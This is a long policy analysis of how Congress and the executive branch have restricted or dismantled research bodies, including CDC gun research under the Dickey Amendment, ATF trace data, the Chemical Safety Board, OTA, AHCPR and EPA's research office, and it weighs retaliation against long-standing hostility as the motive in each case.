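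NIH is a useful comparison because it had the same clause but not the cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) cites a GAO report in which NIH said that it did not find the clause so limiting and still had a broad portfolio on preventing violence. This supports the idea that the cut mattered more than the clause's wording. The comparison is imperfect because NIH is far larger than the injury centre and could withstand more political pressure. NIH also showed limited enthusiasm for firearm research. President Obama told the health agencies in January 2013 to sponsor research into the causes of gun violence, but when *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, a review of the subject, appeared, NIH had since funded only three studies explicitly about firearm injury.

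Members of Congress could also change what the clause appeared to mean without amending it. In 2015 House Republicans wrote in a committee report that the clause's purpose was to prevent activity, "to include data collection", that could in any way lead to future limits on access to guns. That description is much broader than the law and would cover almost any study of gun injuries. Two years later the committee went back to the original wording, but a CDC official planning a five-year study in 2015 couldn't have known that it would.

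Congress tried again in March 2018 to settle whether CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Text accompanying that year's spending law recorded the health secretary's statement that the agency had the authority to do so. Congress did not provide money specifically for the research until December 2019, and it has kept the Dickey Amendment in place.

Although Rosenberg had more reason than most to resent the clause, he wanted Congress to keep it. He told Greenberg that in 1996 it had been a compromise that let nervous legislators keep funding injury prevention without seeming to support gun control, and that it left some room for firearm research. CDC did keep funding some studies for a short time, but the funding collapsed after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999. He also called the amendment a warning that Congress could make life miserable for anyone who did research on guns. The July 1996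 debate supports both descriptions. Obey and Livingston's sentence replaced something harsher, but CDC could see from Dickey's cut what might happen if it relied on the sentence's narrow meaning.

### The case for the restriction

Defenders of the amendment argue that CDC's own conduct provoked it. *Public Health Pot Shots*, published in Reason in 1997 by the criminologist Don Kates and two co-authors, gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that CDC officials had decided what to do about guns before they had the evidence.

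Much of their material is Rosenberg's own words. In 1994 he called for a revolution in how Americans saw guns, like the one that had made smoking "dirty, deadly, and banned". The year before, *Rolling Stone* had reported that he envisioned a long campaign to convince Americans that guns were "first and foremost, a public health menace". According to Kates and his co-authors, a 1987 CDC report by Rosenberg had urged the removal of all firearms from the general population. Since 1979 the Public Health Service, CDC's parent body, had officially aimed to reduce the number of privately owned handguns, starting with a 25% cut by 2000.

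Some of the groups that CDC supported were more openly political. The head of one, the Handgun Epidemic Lowering Plan, called guns "a virus that must be eradicated". In the House debate, Dickey read from a letter in which the group refused a doctor a place at a meeting because the doctor's organisation didn't share its beliefs. Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, described a CDC-funded newsletter that recommended picketing and lobbying. Barr said he had complained to CDC's director, David Satcher, who agreed that this was improper.

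Kates and his co-authors also attacked the science. They accused CDC's researchers of ignoring criminologists who had found frequent defensive use of guns, and complained that nobody could check Kellermann's result because he would not release his full data. They noted that CDC had refused to require grantees to share data as a condition of public funding. They believed such a consistent bias could not be corrected one study at a time.

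Under the Constitution, Congress decides what federal money is for, and nobody is entitled to a grant. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning while refusing to fund abortion counselling in the same programme. A taxpayer who owns guns could reasonably object to paying for a campaign against them, and researchers who want to campaign can find private money. Even Lowey and Castle, the cut's leading opponents, did not object to the clause as a ban on funding such campaigns.

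The Federalist's *No, Government Isn't 'Banned' From Studying Gun Violence* (2018) adds that a $2.6 million cut could hardly have frightened the CDC, whose budget tripled between 1996 and 2010. It suggests that if research collapsed once advocacy was off limits, most of it may have been advocacy. The article cites a report that the CDC funded after Obama's 2013 order as proof that the agency was still free to act.

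The record supports the complaint about advocacy. Rosenberg, who led the programme, wanted guns to lose public acceptance as cigarettes had, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that his centre would welcome all results equally. The newsletter was probably a misuse of research money. A clause against advocacy was a proportionate response to both problems.

The cut is harder to defend on these grounds. It removed the money for all the firearm research, including studies that had passed peer review, as well as the money for newsletters and meetings. Congress could have cancelled the offending grants or made data sharing a condition of new ones, which would have answered Kates's best methodological point. Lowey told the House that GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and the health department's inspector general had all reviewed the programme and that it had passed. The clause was already in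 the bill when the committee voted for the cut, so the cut wasn't needed to forbid advocacy.

Several speakers for the cut plainly disliked research on guns, as well as the slant they saw in it. Barr argued that CDC shouldn't study gun injuries because they aren't a disease, although nobody proposed to stop its work on car crashes or drownings. John Hostettler, an Indiana Republican, said he could save taxpayers $2.6 million by telling them for free that "guns can be dangerous". These arguments and the 1995 attempt to abolish the centre are signs of standing hostility. But the ten senators also complained about how gun-control supporters used the results, and the NRA responded to Kellermann's work in particular. The same coalition seems very unlikely to have defunded a study that found guns kept families safe.

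Some members voted for the cut for reasons other than guns. Obey wanted the money for rural health training, and thought the firearm programme had become so controversial that the money would do more good elsewhere. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, gave the shortage of rural doctors as his main reason. Castle answered that funding for the training programme would rise by about 13 percent even if CDC kept its money, compared with 23 percent if it didn't. Support for rural health care explains some of the votes, but not why the committee took the money from the firearm programme, or why the final law spent the same sum on brain injuries.

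The defence is weakest on the extension to NIH. By December 2011 Rosenberg had been gone for twelve years, and the quotations that alarmed Congress in 1996 came from a different agency. The NRA objected in 2011 to a finding, complaining that "junk science studies" spread a false notion that legal gun ownership was dangerous.

The size of CDC's total budget, which The Federalist cites, is beside the point, because the people who had to take the risk were in a small centre that Congress had nearly closed. The 2013 report only listed questions that researchers ought to study. The article is right that the law never banned the research. In November 2023, 216 House Republicans voted for an actual ban, an amendment forbidding CDC to conduct or support any firearm injury research, according to Wisconsin Independent's *House Republicans vote to defund CDC research into gun violence*. They evidently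 didn't think the 1996 text already banned it. The amendment didn't become law.

On this record, the clause by itself was a defensible restriction on advocacy, and the funding cut was partly retaliation and partly the result of existing hostility. Dickey later became friends with Rosenberg, and in 2015 he said he wished the research had continued.

### Gun traces, political science and chemical hazards

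Other riders have restricted research by quite different routes.

| Rider | What it forbids | Effect on research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey (1996) | Using health department money to advocate or promote gun control | Indirect, through caution | Still renewed; clarified in 2018 |
| Tiahrt (2003) | Releasing gun-trace records to most people outside law enforcement | Denies researchers the detailed data | In force without yearly renewal |
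| Coburn (2013) | Political science grants with no certified security or economic benefit | Blocks most of one field at one agency | Lapsed in January 2014 |
| IRIS clause (proposed for FY2026) | Preparing, issuing or using certain chemical assessments | Blocks the findings themselves | House proposal, with no force unless enacted |

The Tiahrt Amendment, named after Kansas Republican Todd Tiahrt, restricts the release of gun trace records held by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). When police recover a gun from a crime, ATF can trace it to the dealer who first sold it. In 2000 the bureau reported that about 1 percent of dealers accounted for more than half of all traced guns. Cities were suing the gun industry at the time and wanted to use the records as evidence. Congress responded by forbidding ATF to spend money on releasing them to most people outside law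 enforcement, and later also barred their use in civil lawsuits.

Supporters said that wider access to trace data could expose undercover officers and informants. They also argued that the data are misleading, because police don't trace a random sample of crime guns and a large, honest dealer will have more traces than a small one. Both concerns are reasonable, but the second is a reason to analyze the data carefully, which requires access to them.

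This rider is much more precise than Dickey's, and it clearly treats giving a researcher the trace file as disclosure. Congress has since loosened it to let police forces share traces and to allow statistical summaries, but people disagree about how far these exceptions go. In 2020, federal appeals courts split over whether the Freedom of Information Act requires ATF to give outsiders summary figures on request. ATF published an extensive analysis of traces in 2023, so the rider had allowed ATF to release more than the public had been getting. Since FY2012 the main restriction has applied to "each fiscal year thereafter", so it will last until Congress repeals it.

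Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican senator, tried in 2009 to end the National Science Foundation's funding of political science, but the Senate refused. In March 2013 the Senate accepted a narrower restriction he proposed, adding it by voice vote to a spending bill that Congress had to pass to avoid a shutdown. The foundation could fund a political science project only if its director certified that the work promoted national security or the country's economic interests. Coburn argued that studies of the filibuster or of attitudes to the Senate did nothing to save lives or make the country more competitive.

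Unlike Dickey's clause, which permits research unless it promotes gun control, Coburn's barred political science research unless the director certified it, so the agency had to justify every grant. The foundation cancelled its next round of political science grants rather than work out which proposals would qualify. Congress left the clause out of the law it passed in January 2014 and has not restored it. Coburn had opposed the field for years without pointing to a specific result he objected to, so the clause reflects long-standing hostility to the field rather than retaliation for a finding. It may have lapsed partly because no organised lobby wanted it renewed, whereas the NRA was watching for any change to Dickey's.

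The proposed rider against the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) comes closest to forbidding a finding. IRIS is an Environmental Protection Agency programme that estimates how much exposure to a chemical is harmful. Its assessments aren't regulations, but federal and state regulators use them to set pollution limits and plan the clean-up of contaminated sites. Chemical companies have long fought the programme, arguing that its methods overstate the danger. In 2024 IRIS finished an assessment that linked formaldehyde, a widely used industrial chemical, to cancer.

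The House committee's FY2026 bill would have barred the agency from using its money to develop, finalise, issue or use any IRIS assessment. The ban on use matters most, because it would have applied to assessments the agency finished years ago, whatever their quality, while the other bans would have stopped only new work. Like Congress in 1996, the committee combined the restriction with a cut. Reiter, in *Save EPA's Office of Research and Development*, an appeal by the campaign group Earthjustice Action, puts the cut at $233.7 million from a science and technology budget of about $756 million. The Senate committee instead included language to protect the research office that ran IRIS and restore its staff to 2021 levels. The agency's leaders had announced in July 2025 that they were closing that office, and its closure could end the assessments without any rider.

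## Proposals to abolish a body outright

Zeroing out an agency's budget closes the agency, even if the law that created it stays in force, whereas a rider only restricts some of its work. Since 2017 the White House has asked Congress six times to end funding for the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents. Congress refused the first five requests and hasn't settled the sixth. In 1995 a new majority in Congress tried to close two expert bodies and succeeded with one.

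### What the Chemical Safety Board does

Congress created the U.S. Chemical Safety Board in 1990 because many people thought existing agencies weren't investigating chemical disasters properly, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. It opened in 1998. It is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, and no other agency or official may direct the board's investigations, according to AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)*. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms and vote on each report.

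The board publishes what went wrong and recommends changes to companies, trade associations, unions, states and other federal agencies. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations, but it can't fine a company, order a repair or write a regulation. The law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have one less reason to hide things from its investigators.

Its best-known investigation was into the explosion on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had overfilled a distillation tower. A faulty gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid fuel overflowed through the relief system, shot out of a stack open to the air and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers that BP had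 parked close to the unit for a different job.

The board's team spent two years asking why the operators had departed from the start-up procedure and why the mistake was so deadly. An inspector looking for a broken rule could have stopped at the departure itself. The team found that some operators had worked twelve-hour shifts every day for about a month, and that BP had known about some of the faulty instruments and passed up chances to replace the open stack with a safer flare. BP's managers had also judged safety mostly by rates of personal injury, which can be low even when a refinery is close to an explosion.

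The board began recommending changes before its final report. In October 2005 it asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, to write guidance on where companies may put trailers, and the institute published some in 2007. The final report, in March 2007, also criticised the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. OSHA had fined BP more than $21 million after the explosion but had carried out few thorough refinery inspections before it. The board recommended more of them, and OSHA started a national refinery inspection programme that year.

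Without the board, OSHA would still have fined BP. But there would probably have been no public account of the causes that no rule covered, and OSHA would have been the main federal judge of its own inspections.

### Six requests since 2017

| Fiscal year | White House request | Enacted for the board |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Abolish | $11 million |
| 2019 | Abolish | $12 million |
| 2020 | Abolish | $12 million |
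| 2021 | Abolish | $12 million |
| 2022–2025 | Keep (Biden administration) | $13.4 million, rising to $14.4 million |
| 2026 | Close by September 2026 | $14 million |
| 2027 | Abolish | Not settled; running at the 2026 level |

The Republicans who controlled both chambers rejected the first two requests with little dispute. In July 2017 the House committee's Republican chairman, Rodney Frelinghuysen, cited the board as an example of a programme that deserved a share of limited funds (Barab 2017, *Chemical Safety Board survives*). A year later the Senate committee voted unanimously to fund the board and wrote that it expected the board's work to continue (Safety+Health, *Senate joins House in approving budget for CSB*).

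For FY2026, the White House proposed using about $844,000 in emergency funds to close the Chemical Safety Board by September 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025). This time the House committee proposed a 43 percent cut, to $8.2 million, while the Senate committee proposed the full $14.4 million. The final bill provided $14 million and passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

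In its FY2027 request, the White House again proposed no funding for the board. House Republicans initially proposed $8 million, almost the same figure as the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On 26 May 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The board's investigators arrived within days. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat who represents Longview and sits on the Appropriations Committee, introduced an amendment to restore the full $14 million. The committee adopted it on 3 June, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

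The amendment also had Republican support. Dake reported in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (2026) that Gluesenkamp Perez attributed this partly to the timber industry in Idaho, the home state of subcommittee chair Mike Simpson. The accident changed the House bill, but it may not have changed the board's final budget much, because the House had proposed a similar cut the previous year and the Senate had undone nearly all of it.

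The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own version of the bill in November, but the two chambers have not agreed on a final text. The current stopgap law, described in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), funds the board, and the House's pending extension would keep that funding at about the same level.

### Whether this is retaliation

The board did publish a criticism in 2026 that the administration can't have liked. It wrote that the EPA's proposal to loosen its Risk Management Program, a set of rules for preventing chemical accidents, would be "a significant step backwards". The board wanted to keep, among other things, a provision that lets workers stop a job they think is unsafe and a requirement that plants prepare for storms and floods.

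The White House had asked for the board's abolition five times before 2026, so its efforts to close the board began before the board objected. It made the first request in March 2017, two months after Trump took office, when the board had hardly had time to report anything about the new administration. The letter may have annoyed officials, and it could matter in a later budget, but someone who knew only about the five earlier requests would have predicted the sixth.

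The first request provides a better argument for retaliation. In its 2017 explanation, the White House budget office praised some of the board's investigations but complained that its previous management had focused on the need for more regulation of industry. The office was therefore objecting to what the board had recommended. But it objected to a general tendency over many accidents and several years, which is closer to standing hostility than to retaliation, and nobody has connected the proposal to a particular report.

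The administration's current reasons concern whether the board should exist at all. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that the budget office told Oregon Public Broadcasting the board was "an unconstitutional independent agency" whose work duplicated the powers of the EPA and OSHA. The constitutional argument, that the president should control everyone in the executive branch, would apply equally if the board had never criticised anyone.

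The duplication argument is partly true. After a serious accident, all three agencies may send people to the same plant to interview the same workers, but they are looking for different things. After a fatal fire in 2022 at an Ohio refinery then owned by BP and Husky, OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties for failing to follow safety management procedures. The board recommended that refineries adopt policies to control overflows. An overflow had also been the first step in the Texas City disaster. Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises companies on workplace safety, told Bloomberg Government that companies weren't looking to OSHA to replace the board, "and I don't think OSHA can".

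Congress could move the board's investigators into the EPA or OSHA and tell them to keep studying causes. That would address the lack of expertise but not the conflict of interest, since the investigators would then work for a regulator whose rules or inspections might be part of the cause. It also wouldn't save much, because the board's $14 million budget is about a thirtieth of 1 percent of the bill that funds it.

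Critics of the board's management have a stronger case, though the administration hasn't relied on it much lately. GAO, Congress's auditor, asked for changes in 2008, and the board revised how it chose and studied accidents. In 2014 a Republican-led House committee accused the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, of mismanagement and of reprisals against whistleblowers. He resigned the next year under pressure from both the committee and the Obama White House. Investigations also piled up for years. These problems would have been a respectable reason for new leadership in 2017, or even for merging the board into another body, but they are a weak reason to abolish it in 2026, because the board announced in December 2023 that it had cleared its backlog.

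The chemical industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board and called its reports "a valuable resource", even though the board's findings could be expected to make powerful enemies in that industry. *House Bill Would Fully Fund U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (Collette, 2017) reports that many of the industries the board scrutinises were also baffled by the 2017 proposal. Companies gain from learning why a competitor's plant exploded, and the board can't fine companies. ExxonMobil, a council member, did spend years in court resisting parts of the board's subpoenas after a 2015 explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, but there is no public sign that it or any other company asked for the board to be abolished.

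The other bodies in the same request also suggest that the White House was not singling out the board. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) shows that the White House also requested no FY2027 funding for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute, or for a college of American Indian art. Neither conducts investigations that would embarrass a president. The 2026 spending law attached conditions to the board's money, limiting its senior posts and making the EPA's inspector general its inspector general too, but Congress had imposed these in earlier years as well. None of them restricts what the board may investigate or resembles the clause that would have stopped GAO from suing.

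House Republicans proposed deep cuts to the board rather than abolition, so their proposals need a separate explanation. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2025) found no negative comments about the board accompanying the first cut and saw no "special animus" in it, only a committee trying to reduce spending everywhere. That explanation is less convincing for the second cut. The FY2027 bill would have cut the board's funding by about 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for the EPA and 35 percent for the national arts endowment, while total spending in the bill rose slightly. Simpson defended the bill as fiscally responsible, but his office didn't answer a newspaper's questions about the cut to the board, according to ArcaMax. The committee may simply have reused its figure from the year before, and it gave that figure up so easily that it's hard to infer a motive from it.

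Taken together, this looks like standing hostility from the White House, based on its views about regulation and presidential power.

### What a failed proposal still costs

Congress sets the board's budget, but only the president can nominate its members, and nominations have lagged badly. The board hasn't had all five members since 2011, so the shortage predates the abolition requests. In his first term Trump, who wanted to close the board as redundant, appointed one new member, Katherine Lemos. For a long stretch from 2020 she was the only member left to approve the board's reports. Backlogged investigations went back as far as 2016.

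The same thing may be happening again. In June 2025 the board had three members, all nominated by President Biden. A year later it had two, and President Trump had not filled the other three seats. Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, two of the three members in 2025, began five-year terms in early 2022, so at least one more seat should fall vacant in early 2027. Without new nominations, the board could be unable to finish a report even if it keeps its $14 million.

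Staff also have to decide whether to stay. In 2018 the EPA's inspector general reported that the threat of elimination was impeding the board's ability to attract, hire and keep staff. This is what one would expect even of people who think Congress will probably refuse again. Suppose an investigator puts the chance of closure at 5 percent a year. Over five years that comes to:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The 5 percent figure is invented, but an experienced chemical engineer who can get a job at an oil company may well decide that a 23 percent chance of losing a job at the board is too high. The board had just over 40 employees in January 2026, according to TribLive, so a few resignations can stop an investigation.

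The timing of the budget makes this worse, because most of the board's investigations take six to 18 months and its money normally runs out every September. When its team arrived in Longview, the board had guaranteed funding for about four more months. Investigators at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania, where an explosion had killed workers, had been in a similar position the previous winter, waiting to see if Trump would sign the bill. Nobody has measured how much time the board has lost this way, and the general shutdowns and late budgets of recent years would have caused some of the delay anyway.

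Defending the Chemical Safety Board has also required effort from its staff and supporters. In June 2025 the board published a video about what it does, and professional engineers sent nearly 850 messages to Congress in a campaign run by the National Society of Professional Engineers. Because the board's officials belong to the executive branch, they had to include the president's position in their budget document. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* begins by describing how the board promotes safety, then states that the president proposes to eliminate its funding.

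### Two bodies that Congress attacked in 1995

The CSB's opponents have been in the White House, while its defenders in Congress have written the spending bills. In 1995 the roles were reversed. Republicans, who wanted closures and had promised to cut spending, controlled the committees, having just won both chambers for the first time in four decades.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was Congress's own science adviser from the early 1970s until it closed on 29 September 1995. It cost about $22 million a year and wrote long reports on subjects such as nuclear waste, genetic testing and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it.

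People who think a finding led to the office's closure usually point to its work on missile defence. President Reagan wanted a system in space that would make nuclear missiles useless. In a 1984 paper published by the office, the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as the basis for public policy. Supporters of the programme were furious, and the office went on to publish further sceptical reports. Some of those supporters may still have remembered this when the office closed eleven years later.

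The timing counts against the theory, though. Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper appeared, and the office survived. In 1995 its opponents mostly said that its reports took too long, that other bodies could do the same work, and that Congress should cut its own budget before asking others to make sacrifices. Republicans also cut GAO's budget in the same drive. The missile defence reports might have lost the office a few supporters, but no one has shown that they caused the closure. The promise to shrink Congress explains it well enough without them.

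The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), part of the health department, paid for studies of which medical treatments work and convened panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back pain. The panel had reviewed the research and found that most patients recover within weeks without surgery. It advised against spinal fusion, in which a surgeon joins two or more vertebrae, during the first three months unless the patient had a fracture, a dislocation or certain other serious conditions. The leaflet for patients estimated that surgery helps in only about one in 100 cases of low back trouble.

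This finding threatened the incomes of people who could easily tell they were affected. Before the guideline appeared, spine surgeons had already attacked a review, also funded by the agency, that found little good evidence for fusion. One surgeon, Neil Kahanovitz, founded the Center for Patient Advocacy, which lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding. Sofamor Danek, which made screws used in fusion operations, sued to stop the government from using the guideline, and lost. Richard Deyo, who had led the agency's research on back pain, described the campaign with several colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. Deyo and his colleagues had an obvious interest in the dispute, but the lawsuit and the lobbying were public.

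According to Deyo and his colleagues, the House passed a 1996 budget with no money for the agency. The Senate was less hostile, and the agency survived with its budget cut by between a fifth and a quarter.

The surgeons were right that evidence from the average patient can mislead a doctor treating an unusual one, and that a lack of good trials doesn't prove that an operation fails. An insurer might also use a government guideline to refuse to pay. These are reasons to revise a guideline or leave such work to medical societies, but not for Congress to stop paying for research on whether treatments work, including the trials that would have settled the argument about fusion.

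Many Republicans also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan, and some objected to any government advice on how to practise medicine. House leaders were already looking for programmes to eliminate. The agency would probably have faced a cut in 1995 even without the back guideline. The guideline added an organised group of doctors who wanted the agency gone and could present that demand as a defence of patients. Of the two cases from 1995, only this one has an identified finding behind it, and only this agency survived.

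Differences in who relied on the two bodies help to explain that. The agency paid for research at universities and medical schools across the country, and doctors' organisations outside spine surgery found its work useful, so many people outside Washington had a reason to call their senators. OTA mainly served congressional committees. Its reports had usually begun as requests from committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs lost their posts after the election. OTA was useful to a few hundred legislators of both parties, but that gave it little protection because their constituents lost nothing when it closed.

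The office had Republican defenders, chiefly Amo Houghton of New York. In June 1995 the House voted narrowly to keep a smaller version of it, with money taken from the Library of Congress. The Senate, which saved the health agency, would not agree to do the same for OTA, and the final bill contained only enough money to close it.

President Clinton could also more easily help AHCPR, because it was part of his own administration and its budget was one item in a much larger fight with Congress. OTA worked for Congress, and presidents by custom let Congress decide what to spend on its own staff. Closing OTA also let the new majority say they had removed a whole agency from their own budget, which they couldn't have said if they had only cut its funding.

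AHCPR could also give up the work that surgeons objected to, and in 1996 it stopped writing guidelines. The surgeons had failed to abolish the agency, but it would issue no more guidelines advising patients against surgery. OTA had no similar concession to offer, because its opponents wanted the money saved by closing it and were not objecting to a particular report.

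## Dismantling from inside the executive: EPA research, the climate assessment and weapons testing

The Chemical Safety Board has survived so far because Congress keeps funding it, but funding protects a body less when the administration acts without asking Congress. The president's appointees run most of the bodies that Congress funds, so they can lay off staff, cancel contracts, cap the size of an office or withhold its money while the appropriation remains in force. In 2025 the second Trump administration used all four methods on bodies that produce or support independent findings.

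### The EPA's research office

From its founding in 1970, EPA had a separate research office, the Office of Research and Development, which measured pollutants, studied how toxic they were and developed ways to clean them up. The EPA offices that write the rules on air, water and chemicals used its results. The scientists who judged a pollutant's danger therefore didn't work for the officials who decided what to do about it.

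In March 2017 the White House proposed cutting the office's funding from about $483 million to $250 million. Congress, where Republicans then controlled both chambers, kept the funding close to its existing level and turned down similar requests over the next three years. By FY2025 EPA's research programmes had $501.4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). The White House asked for $299 million for FY2026, a cut of 40 percent.

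This time the agency didn't wait for Congress to answer. On 2 May 2025 EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced that he would move the office's scientists to other parts of the agency. On 18 July, ten days after the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with mass layoffs, EPA said it was eliminating the office. The office had 1,540 positions at the time, Daly (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*. Earlier in the year, Democratic staff in the House had seen agency documents indicating that as many as 1,155 scientists could lose their jobs.

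Zeldin mainly argued that the changes would save money. EPA said they would save nearly $750 million, but the research programmes cost only $501.4 million, so much of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably from the 3,700 job cuts across the agency. EPA also argued that scientists would be more useful alongside the people who write rules. Its spokeswoman said all the office's laboratory work would continue.

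The second argument is reasonable, since EPA's vehicle emissions laboratory has belonged to the air office, a regulatory office, since the 1970s and has evidently done serious work there. The Congressional Research Service took no side, noting that each arrangement has advantages and that any gain in efficiency "remains to be seen".

Christopher Frey, who ran the research office under President Biden, thought EPA would lose its scientific independence under the plan. He objected mainly to the replacement, a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions inside the administrator's own office. Political appointees supervise it, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026), a Harvard Law School tracker entry. Frey was defending an organisation he had led, but the change is real, because an appointee who dislikes a line of research can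 now end it without a dispute between two offices that might have attracted attention.

EPA's promise about the laboratories was also doubtful. At its human studies laboratory in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, volunteers breathed measured amounts of polluted air in large sealed chambers. EPA said it was transferring the work to a nearby campus. Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former senior official in the research office, told E&E News that nobody could move the chambers and that the work had stopped (Reilly, 2025, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*).

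By February 2026 only 132 people remained in the research office, a fall of more than 90 percent in about a year. EPA lost fewer scientists than this suggests, because it had transferred hundreds of them to other offices. The air office alone had received about 75 by the end of July 2025. But a toxicologist in the air office works on whatever that office needs that year, which makes decade-long studies hard to justify.

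On 4 June 2026 the conservative outlet Townhall published an EPA official's assurance that science at the agency was "alive and well", with work under way on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals (Arcand (2026), in *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency*). The same day Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reported a statement from inside the agency that the administration's priorities influence its research. The two accounts are compatible, because EPA can do good research on microplastics while its political leaders decide which other subjects it leaves alone.

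### IRIS and the chemical industry

The research office also ran IRIS, the chemical assessment programme that House Republicans tried to stop with a rider. An IRIS assessment has two main steps. Scientists first review studies of animals and of exposed people, often factory workers, to decide whether a chemical causes cancer or some other harm. They then estimate how the harm increases with the dose. For a carcinogen in the air, the result is a "unit risk", the added chance of cancer from breathing one microgram per cubic metre for a lifetime. At low concentrations:

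added lifetime risk = unit risk × concentration

In 2016 IRIS put the unit risk of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, at about 0.005. At that value, people living with 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre have an added risk of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the most that EPA normally accepts from industrial air pollution. If the unit risk were 30 times lower, the air could contain 0.6 micrograms per cubic metre before reaching the same limit. Whether a company has to install expensive equipment can therefore depend on one number in an assessment.

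More than 80 industry groups, led by the American Chemistry Council, lobbied for the change at EPA, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump administration's elimination of EPA’s research office weakens chemical risk oversight*, which summarizes reporting by Inside Climate News. The groups argued that IRIS lacked transparency and threatened access to "critical chemistries". The council had lobbied to keep the Chemical Safety Board, but IRIS assessments, unlike the board's reports, can lead to limits on the chemicals that the council's members sell.

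The industry's scientific complaints had some basis. In 2011 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, criticised an IRIS draft on formaldehyde for not explaining its methods clearly. Texas regulators later calculated a far lower risk from ethylene oxide than IRIS had, using much of the same evidence. But IRIS changed its methods after the 2011 criticism, and in 2023 another Academies panel supported the main conclusions of a new formaldehyde draft. The complaint about transparency was therefore weaker by the time EPA closed the office.

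The industry's campaign was at least partly a response to findings, including those on formaldehyde and ethylene oxide. It is harder to show that the campaign caused the closure. IRIS was a small part of an office with hundreds of projects, and Zeldin could have shut IRIS down without cutting research on drinking water. The White House had tried to halve the office in 2017, seven years before IRIS finished its formaldehyde assessment.

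Another possible trigger was dissent by EPA's own staff. In early July 2025, two weeks before it announced the closure, the agency put 139 employees on leave for signing a "declaration of dissent" from its policies. But Zeldin had published his reorganisation plan in May, before the declaration appeared. *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency's Assault on Science* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that EPA had also begun in January to shut down research projects on climate change and environmental justice, and that it fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher with 18 years at the agency, for objecting. His firing would be retaliation for speaking up, but the projects ended because of their subjects, not their results.

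Some of the closure's supporters wanted to get rid of particular results. Steve Milloy, a former coal company executive, called the end of the human studies laboratory "a great start" and urged the administration to use the controversy over the lab's experiments to undo EPA's rules on soot. He calls the evidence that soot kills people "lies". Milloy doesn't speak for EPA. A National Academies review found that the experiments carried little long-term risk for volunteers and produced data that researchers couldn't get in other ways.

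The closure seems to result mainly from long-standing hostility to environmental regulation and the science behind it. Anger at specific IRIS findings probably contributed, though how much is unclear. Internal documents could help to settle this. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in October 2026 that EPA had not produced any documents in response to her requests since January 2025 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). As a member of the minority she couldn't issue a subpoena, but her party takes control of the House in January.

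The effects on the public are also still unclear. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, August 2026) reported that the EPA's estimates of this risk were missing that year. Communities have long used the estimates to pressure polluters. The estimates depend on unit risks like the one for ethylene oxide, but nobody has shown that the office's closure caused the gap.

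### Whether the 2026 spending law allowed the closure

While EPA was moving staff out, the House appropriations committee adopted the president's figure for research and supported "workforce reshaping" at the agency. But the Senate appropriations committee wrote that it was "appalled" and told EPA to stop at once. The final law of 23 January 2026 provided $744.2 million for science and technology, a broader category that includes the research programmes. On 13 February, EPA notified Congress that it would eliminate the research office and move its money to other programmes.

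Opponents made two main legal arguments in the National Environmental Health Association's (NEHA's) *Please Prevent EPA from Reprogramming Appropriated Funds* (2026), a letter from 86 organisations and individuals, including NEHA, to the leaders of both committees.

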